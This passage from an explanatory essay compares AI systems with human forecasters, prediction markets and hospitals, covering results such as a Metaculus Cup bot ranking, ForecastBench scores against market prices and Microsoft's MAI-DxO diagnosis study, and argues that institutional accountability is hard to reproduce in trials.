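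How well an AI system does against individual people depends heavily on who those people are. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd in Metaculus's spring 2026 Cup, a contest open to people and machines. That put it in the top 3% of 1,130 human participants, but it also ranked 33rd among the 54 most active, which is below the middle. The news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that stronger systems took the top two places in the following Cup. A company that wants to know whether AI can replace its forecasters should therefore compare it with people who forecast regularly.

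### The untested comparison with institutions

Of everything compared in these trials, a market is the closest to an institution. Its price combines what thousands of traders know, and traders who are wrong lose money. For some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on future events, so they could match the market by copying that price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the results for the 527 forecasters, both human and AI, tested up to August 2026. Of those who had answered enough such questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had seen, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for luck. This allowance matters because testing 527 forecasters separately at the usual 5% level would produce about 26 apparent winners even if all of them were exactly as good as the market. The two that came closest to beating the price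 were an AI system and the superforecasters' median.

So matching the best individual forecasters does not mean that an AI system can beat the institutions that pool what forecasters know. Some of the market's traders probably use AI, though, so the comparison is not purely between people and AI. A market also does much less than a hospital or a research institute, because it only has to produce a number and somebody else settles the question.

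No trial has compared an AI system with a whole hospital, which has its patients' records, laboratories that can run new tests, colleagues who check each other's decisions, and local knowledge such as which ward has a free bed. A hospital also has the burden of coordinating hundreds of specialists. Microsoft's diagnosis study scored answers against the diagnoses that hospital doctors and pathologists had established for each of the journal's cases, so its simulation could not have shown MAI-DxO doing better than the hospitals. The hospitals' success can't be compared with MAI-DxO's 83%, because their staff had a real patient, tissue samples and much more time.

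Microsoft's stated goal is higher: medical superintelligence, which it defines as surpassing the strongest health systems run by people, in both reasoning and coordination, at every stage of care. The study it has planned with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston comes closer to that comparison because the human side will be a working hospital. According to Сизов, patients will get their normal care, including triage, specialist consultations and treatment. Those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. Because the hospital will still treat the patients, the study can more easily measure how often the two agree than which would have left patients healthier. The simulation also "did not establish patient outcomes", according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

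Comparisons in research and business face similar difficulties. The unit distance result had no human comparison group, because nobody had paid a team of geometers and number theorists to look for a counterexample with the same persistence. In the P&G study, the researchers could rate proposals but could not observe which ones the company later developed or sold. After the proposal stage, a company's engineers build prototypes, its lawyers review safety claims, and its managers cancel most projects. A proposal that looks excellent after one day may fail at any of these stages, and the next team can use the records of that failure.

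Responsibility is the hardest part to reproduce in an experiment. A bot loses points for a bad forecast, but patients can sue a hospital that misdiagnoses them, and regulators can make it investigate and change its procedures. These pressures make hospitals slower and sometimes too cautious, but they also give staff a reason to find out when they were wrong. To test an AI system on equal terms, researchers would have to let it order tests, follow patients for months and deal with its own mistakes, with some organisation legally answerable for the results. The trial would then compare two institutions, one of which relies more on AI.
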